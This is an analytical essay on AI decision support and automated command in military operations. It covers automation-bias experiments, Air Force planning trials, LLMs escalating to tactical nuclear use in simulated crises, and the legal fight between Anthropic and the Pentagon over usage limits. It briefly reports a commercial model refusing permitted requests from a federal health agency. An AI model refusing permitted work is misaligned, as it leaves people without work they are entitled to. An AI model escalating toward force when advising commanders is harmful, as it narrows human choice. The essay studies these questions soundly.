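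This is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to software. But reducing their aversion to it helps only if its recommendations are sound. An explanation that persuades more officers to approve a strike on Hale's warehouse does harm. Study participants may also look more carefully than they would ten hours into a shift with 300 targets still waiting.

Australian researchers tested a simpler kind of advice, software labels on a screen. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 trainee officers to play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each officer watched 12 short videos of someone carrying a rifle, handgun, camera or phone, and decided each time whether to shoot. The labels were correct, incorrect or absent.

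The labels made no significant difference, but the object the person held did. In one set of clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle and 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera. Participants usually felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones.

The researchers suggest that some of the worry and some of the optimism about this technology are premature. But the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 27 people saw the blurred videos, in which labels should matter most. For those videos, the estimated chance of correctly shooting at the rifle was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, yet even this difference was not statistically significant.

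### Are two better than one?

None of these experiments shows whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to address this question. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

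| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **AI studied** | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| **Human with AI, compared with human alone** | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| **Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone** | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

People usually do better with help from AI, but adding a person to a good AI system often makes the results worse. The 2024 analysis cites an experiment with several tasks that shows why. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In a bird classification test, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably better at judging when to overrule the AI.

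The results behind these averages vary widely between studies, and the last row for 2026 is based on only 171 results. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for that analysis, and the researchers made small checks. Average performance is also an incomplete guide to targeting, because it usually gives every error equal weight. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten missile launchers as targets and prevents a strike on one school lowers the system's accuracy, but many people would still want that reviewer.

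Some reviewers improve on a machine's decisions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. Software alone did better than unaided people on every requirement. People who used the software caught most of its mistakes and did at least as well as the software alone on most requirements.

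### The USS Vincennes

The Vincennes shootdown of 1988 is often cited as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired on the airliner about seven minutes later. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain that a descending F-14 fighter was approaching.

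Navy investigators concluded that one operator had probably picked up a military transponder code from a different aircraft near the airport. Others then interpreted what they saw and heard to fit the idea of an attacking fighter, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". Someone warned that the supposed fighter might be a commercial flight, but the decision did not change.

Aegis supplied altitude and transponder data, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft the data described. They misread correct data under great stress, with a display that did not show the rate of climb. They did not decide to distrust the software. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

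This distinction changes the remedy. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of computers would have been useless or harmful. A warning that the aircraft was climbing might have helped, as might a second person who read the altitude from the screen without first hearing about an F-14. The captain had formal authority over the decision to fire, but he relied on spoken reports from people who had already influenced one another.

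### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human review of government algorithms can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee these algorithms. The research he reviewed suggested that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as spot bad advice and override it. The policies still make a flawed system look safe, so an agency can justify adopting it by saying that an official will check each result. When something goes wrong, the official may take the blame instead of the people who chose or built the system.

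Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

Others make similar arguments about armed forces. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the person in the loop may be "ornamental", particularly since people under stress are more likely to defer to a machine. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that policymakers presume targeting software preserves the human role if it only advises, and so have neglected it. If so, having an officer approve the software's advice has already made it seem to need less scrutiny, which is the effect Green describes.

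Green's claim about human ability looks too general, because the court reviewers caught most of the software's errors and the cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But both groups had a well-defined task and something to check the advice against, which Hale may not have. The results therefore support Green's demand that agencies test each arrangement before relying on it.

His point about legitimacy is stronger, because even a capable reviewer considers only the question the system was built to settle. An official who checked the arithmetic in every Robodebt case would have found it correct and approved hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Only someone with the power to reject the use of income averaging could have stopped the scheme.

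### Better training and better screens

One promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Hale would look at the pictures, write down what she thinks the warehouse is, and only then open the recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which deciding first reduced overreliance. But *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of software for cybersecurity analysts, notes that delaying the advice can lead people, especially experienced ones, to rely on it too little.

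*ContextBuddy* tries a different design, which shows evidence for and against each possible type of attack and recommends none of them. Hale's screen might list lorries arriving at night on one side and a daily queue of civilians on the other. She would have to weigh the evidence herself, but would still depend on the software to include the queue.

*Human-AI Complementarity* reports that explanations and confidence scores do not consistently help people decide when to trust a system, and can increase overreliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analysis written by a language model had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how much they relied on the AI. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone, but cannot show that the explanations caused those gains.

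Differences in feedback may explain some of these mixed results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten. Where people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where they received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but too uncertain to establish a real gain. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the pattern is a good reason to run a trial but only weak evidence that feedback helps. An effect is plausible, however, because people can learn which explanations to trust only by finding out which ones were wrong.

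Feedback is hard to provide in war because the truth about a building may emerge months later or never, but training can provide it sooner. Airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images and immediately show screeners whether they spotted them. A headquarters could similarly test approvers on a simulated queue of old cases with known outcomes, including buildings that had changed use. It should keep these test cases out of the live queue, where approving one by mistake could lead to a strike.

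The same exercise would test whether instruction works. The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question a classification, and it could compare how many false tracks they catch before and after the course. A headquarters could measure how many bad targets Hale and her colleagues reject when they have 86 seconds for each and when they have 30 minutes. It could then set the pace of strikes by what its reviewers can actually check. No armed force appears to have published such figures.

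## From advice to automated command

Besides approving strikes on individual targets, a headquarters decides which units go where and when, and software now drafts those plans too. Suppose Colonel Reyes, a brigade commander, has to hold a bridge until noon on Friday so that a hospital convoy can cross. Her planning software could take over the work in five steps.

| Step | What the software does | What Reyes does |
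|---|---|---|
| **1. Drafts** | Produces several plans for defending the bridge | Compares them with her own ideas |
| **2. Ranks** | Puts plan A first and plan B second | Usually reads plan A first |
| **3. Writes orders** | Fills in the units, routes and times for plan A | Reads the orders and presses "send" |
| **4. Sends unless stopped** | Sends the orders after two minutes | Can press "stop" |
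| **5. Reassigns** | Moves units as the battle changes | Finds out afterwards |

If Reyes is asleep, wounded or cut off by jamming, no orders go out at step 3, but at step 4 the software sends them anyway. Step 4 is therefore the point at which a decision-support system formally becomes automated command, meaning software that itself sets tasks, allocates forces or issues orders within limits people have set. In practice, control may pass to the software earlier, for example if Reyes has 40 sets of orders to read and only a minute for each.

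### From intent to a plan

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Reyes might say: "Hold the bridge until noon on Friday so that the hospital convoy can cross, and keep the fighting out of the town." A planning system needs something more exact:

- **Goal:** the highest chance of controlling the bridge at 12:00 on Friday
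- **Constraints:** no artillery fire within 500 metres of the town, and one company in reserve
- **Courses of action:** plans that say which forces do what, where and when

It also needs a way to compare the plans. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success and 30 expected casualties, while plan B has a 74% chance and 12 casualties. A simple formula would be:

Score = chance of success (in percentage points) − w × expected casualties

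If w is 0.2, plan A scores 74 and plan B scores 71.6. If w is 0.5, plan A scores 65 and plan B scores 68. The ranking changes at w = 6 ÷ 18, or about 0.33, which means accepting three more casualties for each extra percentage point. Whoever chooses w makes one of the hardest decisions in the battle, perhaps in an office months before it begins.

In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) want officers to adjust such weights themselves. With the future US Army planning software they envision, officers would also state objectives in ordinary language, correct a draft plan ("approach from the opposite direction") and set limits such as a minimum height above mountains.

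Translating an order into a program's objective can still lose the reason for the order. If the convoy crosses early, on Thursday, a captain who knows why the bridge matters will ask to withdraw. A program that maximises control of the bridge at noon on Friday will keep defending it, and soldiers may die defending a crossing that is no longer needed. Likewise, the order to "keep the fighting out of the town" has become only a limit on artillery, which does not stop infantry from driving the enemy into the streets.

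Human staffs misunderstand orders too, but they have habits for catching mistakes, such as repeating an order, putting it in their own words and talking it over. McDowell and colleagues warn that new technology often replaces these habits. Before Reyes approves anything, a planning system could imitate one of them by showing how it has interpreted the purpose and what would make it stop.

An early working example was COA-GPT, which the Army researchers Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich described in 2024. They gave a language model a mission and a description of the battlefield, and it wrote courses of action within seconds. In a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, its plans scored better than those of other AI methods but led to more friendly casualties, a combination that is possible under the formula above.

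The Army took a later version to a large exercise in California in July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the program's manager, Amar Marathe, still considers communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. The current version lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. Drawing should help them show where to go, but it is hard to convey the reason in a drawing.

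### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures on planning software than most armed forces have. These figures come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. At each event, companies write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software for choosing a weapon to use against an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the software was 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, recalled in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests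 Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster. The two officers may have had different tools or averages in mind, but the public accounts do not explain the difference.

The accounts also differed in tone. The Department of War's announcement, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Robert Claude said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, one tool might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, and thought two weeks was too short to build in proper checks. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, told DefenseScoop that the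 tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

Both views fit the figures. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, which would leave about 90 invalid options per problem. No battle manager can read 300 options in a few minutes, so their ranking largely determines which one the manager chooses. According to the announcement, one change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share to more than 90%, but this is a projection.

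In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to solve problems that required whole courses of action, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per course of action** | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| **Viable and tactically valid** | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

These figures come from Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They compare typical people with the best software tool. Henley gives no average for the tools and no score for the best human team, so the gap between an ordinary tool and a good team could be much smaller.

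Ohlund gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them work outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, which people forgot under pressure but the best software retained. However, the company behind the 97% had first cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. A staff in a real crisis might have nobody to do that. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

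The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Robert Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 involved weather, and the 97% figure therefore gives little reason to think that developers have solved that problem. No one tested the plans against an enemy who was trying to defeat them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, a modest assessment that seems to fit the evidence best.

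Generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps needed for an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, errors were independent and nobody caught them, all 13 would be right about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). An experiment in May 2026 began to join the steps. Tools from different teams identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action in one workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund, whose analysis was still under way, reported trends in speed and in the number of options but no error rate for the whole chain.

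Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later sprint added changes to the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. This is a harder and more useful test, because a plan can become unlawful during an operation. Henley gives no performance figures.

### Planning agents in the United States, NATO and China

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and operates other programs to do so. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By that description, it belongs at the first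 two steps of Reyes's table. But the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which could also include later steps.

An earlier project, Thunderforge, was meant to automate more of the planning paperwork. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI, the company leading it, was to supply the Pacific and European commands with software that drafts operations plans and orders and automatically simulates courses of action. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% cut in planning time, but this is the seller's own figure and measures only speed.

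Other plans point toward the more automated levels in the table. A Space Force colonel said in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (U.S. Space Force) that the department is moving beyond simple decision-support systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

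Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two doubts about AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it cannot reliably do tasks that need more. This limits what a model can do in a single quick answer, but agents can get round part of the limit by writing out intermediate steps or handing a calculation to another program. A defence intelligence official, who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

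NATO declared its version of Maven fully operational in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation is also developing a system with AI agents that would run around the clock to support political and military decisions. France prefers its own software. According to Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026), the French Army has built a language model for staff officers and named it Berthier, after Napoleon's chief of staff. Berthier turned Napoleon's intentions into orders.

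China's progress is harder to judge, because much of the public evidence consists of what its armed forces write about or want to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the military was seeking decision-support systems, among other things. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 articles in publications related to the Chinese military, describe AI as increasingly central to its strategy. The newsletter China: Technosphere reports in *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* that units already use a language model launched in 2023 to plan and allocate forces. But according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, some powerful Chinese institutions back the use of models from the company DeepSeek, while others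 remain sceptical.

### Over-centralisation and Boyd's loop

Mission command developed in the nineteenth century, when Prussian armies became too large and spread out for one person to direct in detail. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke gave subordinates general directives and encouraged them to think for themselves. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that networks and automation will reverse this. A general who can see every squad on a screen may start directing them like a chess player instead of guiding them like a coach. Political leaders could bypass both their expert staff and the headquarters between them and the troops. With fast, precise options available, they might even start preventive wars "not because they must but because they can".

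Planning software could plausibly centralise command, but it can also help officers act independently. McDowell and colleagues imagine a major whose communications the enemy has jammed, but who can use planning software on her own vehicles to choose a new attack without asking anyone. If an enemy can cut the link to headquarters, an army has a strong reason to leave decisions with officers like her. Whether the software centralises command probably depends more on who may change a plan than on who can see it.

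Simonetti and Tripodi analyse command using a model by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect technology to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but expect deciding to still require a person, at least as a supervisor.

James Johnson, a scholar of strategy and technology, argued in a later article that this division does not work. Boyd used "orientation" to mean making sense of observations through experience, culture and training. Orientation shapes what people look for and which options they consider, so they exercise judgment before they decide. Johnson concluded that AI cannot safely replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that the boundary between machine prediction and human judgment will blur.

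Suppose the software labels 30 vehicles near the bridge as an enemy company and offers Reyes three ways to stop it. She still makes the decision, but all her options assume an attack. An officer who knew the area might see the same vehicles as lorries on their way to the Thursday market. Johnson's argument therefore undermines the idea that automating everything except the decision does not affect the decision.

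Software may be no worse than people at interpreting events. Commanders have always relied on others to do this, and the crew of the Vincennes did it disastrously. Reyes can ask an intelligence officer, and perhaps a language model, why the vehicles look hostile. She knows what the officer got right or wrong last time, but she has less of a record for judging a model that its supplier updates every few months.

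### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues' worry is nearly the opposite of Simonetti and Tripodi's. Diplomats and campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this phrase assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command. A commander would state the intent, set the acceptable risk and define the desired outcome, and the machine would work out how to achieve it within those limits.

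This realistically describes one person supervising 50 drones, since nobody can steer 50 at once. Whether a machine can take part in mission command is less clear. Hepworth and colleagues compare machines with the principles of mission command, which include trust, shared understanding, intent, initiative and acceptance of risk, and answer "yes and no" for several of them.

A machine can receive a goal without detailed instructions. A language model can probably also infer that the bridge no longer matters once the convoy has crossed, whereas a scoring formula could do so only if its designer had thought of that case. Initiative is more difficult because Australian doctrine treats it as a duty, and a captain who abandons the bridge early must be ready to defend that choice to Reyes. Software can depart from a plan, but it has no duty and nothing to lose. People must also trust each other,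 whereas Reyes can rely on a machine only as far as tests have shown how it behaves.

The limits are therefore the most important practical part of the proposal. Kate Devitt's comparison with advance medical directives supports setting them when there is time to think. Medicine also shows the method's weakness. In 2004 Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider, who study medical decisions, argued that living wills had largely failed, partly because people could not foresee what they would want in illnesses they had never had. They preferred that patients name someone to decide for them.

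A commander such as Reyes might let the software move units freely on her side of the river but forbid it to cross, under an order that expires at noon on Friday. The software would refer any situation outside those terms to a named officer. If the officer is unreachable, the software needs a safe default, but in war even stopping can be dangerous, because a unit that halts in the open when its radio fails is an easy target.

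### When automated systems react to each other

Limits on one automated system do not determine what happens when it interacts with another. Suppose each side's software responds to an attack with 20% more force than the attack used. After ten exchanges, the force would be about 6.2 times its original level (1.2¹⁰). If each side responded with 10% less force instead, it would fall to about 35% of the original level (0.9¹⁰). Faster exchanges produce the same results but give leaders less time to notice the pattern and change the rule. They would have ten days at one exchange a day, but only ten minutes at one a minute.

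On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the two American market regulators, high-frequency trading firms first bought many of these contracts and then sold them rapidly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

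The price of the contract fell by about 5% in a few minutes, and panic selling spread to individual shares. Some briefly traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Each program was following its own rule. The failure came from their combined behavior, so testing any one program alone might have revealed nothing wrong.

The exchange's computer stopped the fall in the futures market with a simple mechanism, a five-second pause in trading. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. That June, regulators introduced circuit breakers that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

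People still disagree about the cause. The futures exchange disputed the emphasis on the fund's order, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, some of them that day. Circuit breakers also have side effects. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses made it harder for traders to value some funds.

The comparison with stock exchanges is most useful for an army's own systems. A headquarters can pause all its planning agents if they order more than a set number of moves in ten minutes, much as an exchange pauses trading. The comparison is weaker between enemies, because both sides of a trade use the same exchange, which can stop them together and cancel the worst trades. Opposing armies have no shared authority that can do this, a side that pauses alone may lose, and nobody can cancel a missile strike.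 The armies would have to agree beforehand on a pause and on a signal for it that is as visible to both as a share price.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied this kind of interaction by letting language models play governments. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored de-escalation at −2, posturing at 4 and the use of nuclear weapons at 60. They tested five models in three scenarios: no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

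All five models escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps. In the setting without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to about 26. Nuclear strikes were rare and occurred most often with a raw version of GPT-4 that developers had not trained to follow instructions safely. A military staff would be unlikely to use that version.

Those models are now old, but the worry remains with newer ones. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2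 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

A simulated crisis may predict little about a real one, since nobody dies in it, the menu offers nuclear weapons as one option among many, and the models were trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises escalate. The 95% figure comes from 21 games and describes Payne's scenarios, not the probability of war. No government appears to be planning to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

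This objection holds for the headline rates but is weaker against comparisons within a study. If the same model becomes far more aggressive when a deadline is added, that matters to a staff that consults it under time pressure. These studies also partly avoid a problem with human wargames, where a student might play a president without being able to show how a real one would act. The model in the game may be the same one a headquarters uses, though with different instructions.

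A rate of escalation is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would do. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models play the same crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and the instructions. When the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among the players, they agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that all the players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome.

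Researchers could test planning software more usefully by giving a model and a group of officers the same file on a border incident, asking each for three courses of action, and counting how many involve force. If all three of the model's options are attacks, a commander may never see the option to wait, despite keeping full formal authority to decide.

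## Who decides what the software permits

Colonel Reyes can choose only from what her planning software offers. Suppose she asks it for a raid across the river and gets no plan. This could happen for at least six reasons, and they might all look the same on her screen.

| Control | Why Reyes gets no plan | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Design default** | The map stops at the river unless a user extends it | The supplier, and the officials who wrote the requirements |
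| **Access right** | Her account cannot open data on the far bank | The army's own administrators |
| **Update** | The latest version no longer includes the raid planner | The supplier writes it, and the army tests and installs it |
| **Trained refusal** | The language model declines to plan raids | The model's developer |
| **Licence term** | The contract forbids this use, so engineers left it out | Both sides, when they negotiate the contract |
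| **Off switch** | The provider has cut the satellite link | Whoever runs the servers or the network |

These controls matter more as armed forces move towards "software-defined defence", in which a force's abilities depend increasingly on software that engineers can change without replacing the hardware. An update can make a drone resistant to a new kind of jamming overnight, and whoever writes the updates can also leave a function out.

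*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes several of these controls in a working military system. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the safeguard only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests.

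Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before approving. Anthropic's usage policy for the military is therefore a contractual promise that the company has no technical means of enforcing.

A model trained to refuse certain requests does so without anyone consulting a contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which declined some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

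### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon came to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

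That autumn, as the two sides discussed a new deployment, the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

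On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

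The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed within 180 days. According to CGTN (2026), no US company had publicly received such a designation before.

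### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Lin added that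 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The second case went directly to an appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

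Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the judges' reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that the term means deceptive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a contract.

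The two rulings are compatible on the technology. Anthropic cannot change the Claude model that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how the next model will behave. The same is true of every company that supplies a language model, so that control over future models cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

The courts disagree about motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term, not because of its views. That is plausible for the exclusion from military systems, the only measure before that court. The same explanation is much less plausible for the ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors, and Lin's fits better, because that ban reached far beyond the Pentagon's own software.

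On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent reported later that month that seventeen people, including former US officials, supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force going into December 2026. Lin's ruling had set aside the other measures, but Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against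 it.

### Who may limit a state's use of force

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress makes the laws, while nobody elected Amodei. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

There is also a practical argument. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer with 50 seconds to stop a missile does not have time to call. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The company suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use. Still, a commander has good reason to worry that a supplier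 might change its mind during an operation.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that it knew how its model fails and that the model could not handle some uses safely. At the hearing in May, its lawyer said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

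This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer that rates a winch for two tonnes is not claiming authority over an army that wants to lift five. The limit on weapons would lose its justification if tests showed that a later model was reliable enough. Amodei objects to mass surveillance partly because, he argues, the law is out of date, but deciding what the law should allow is a job for Congress.

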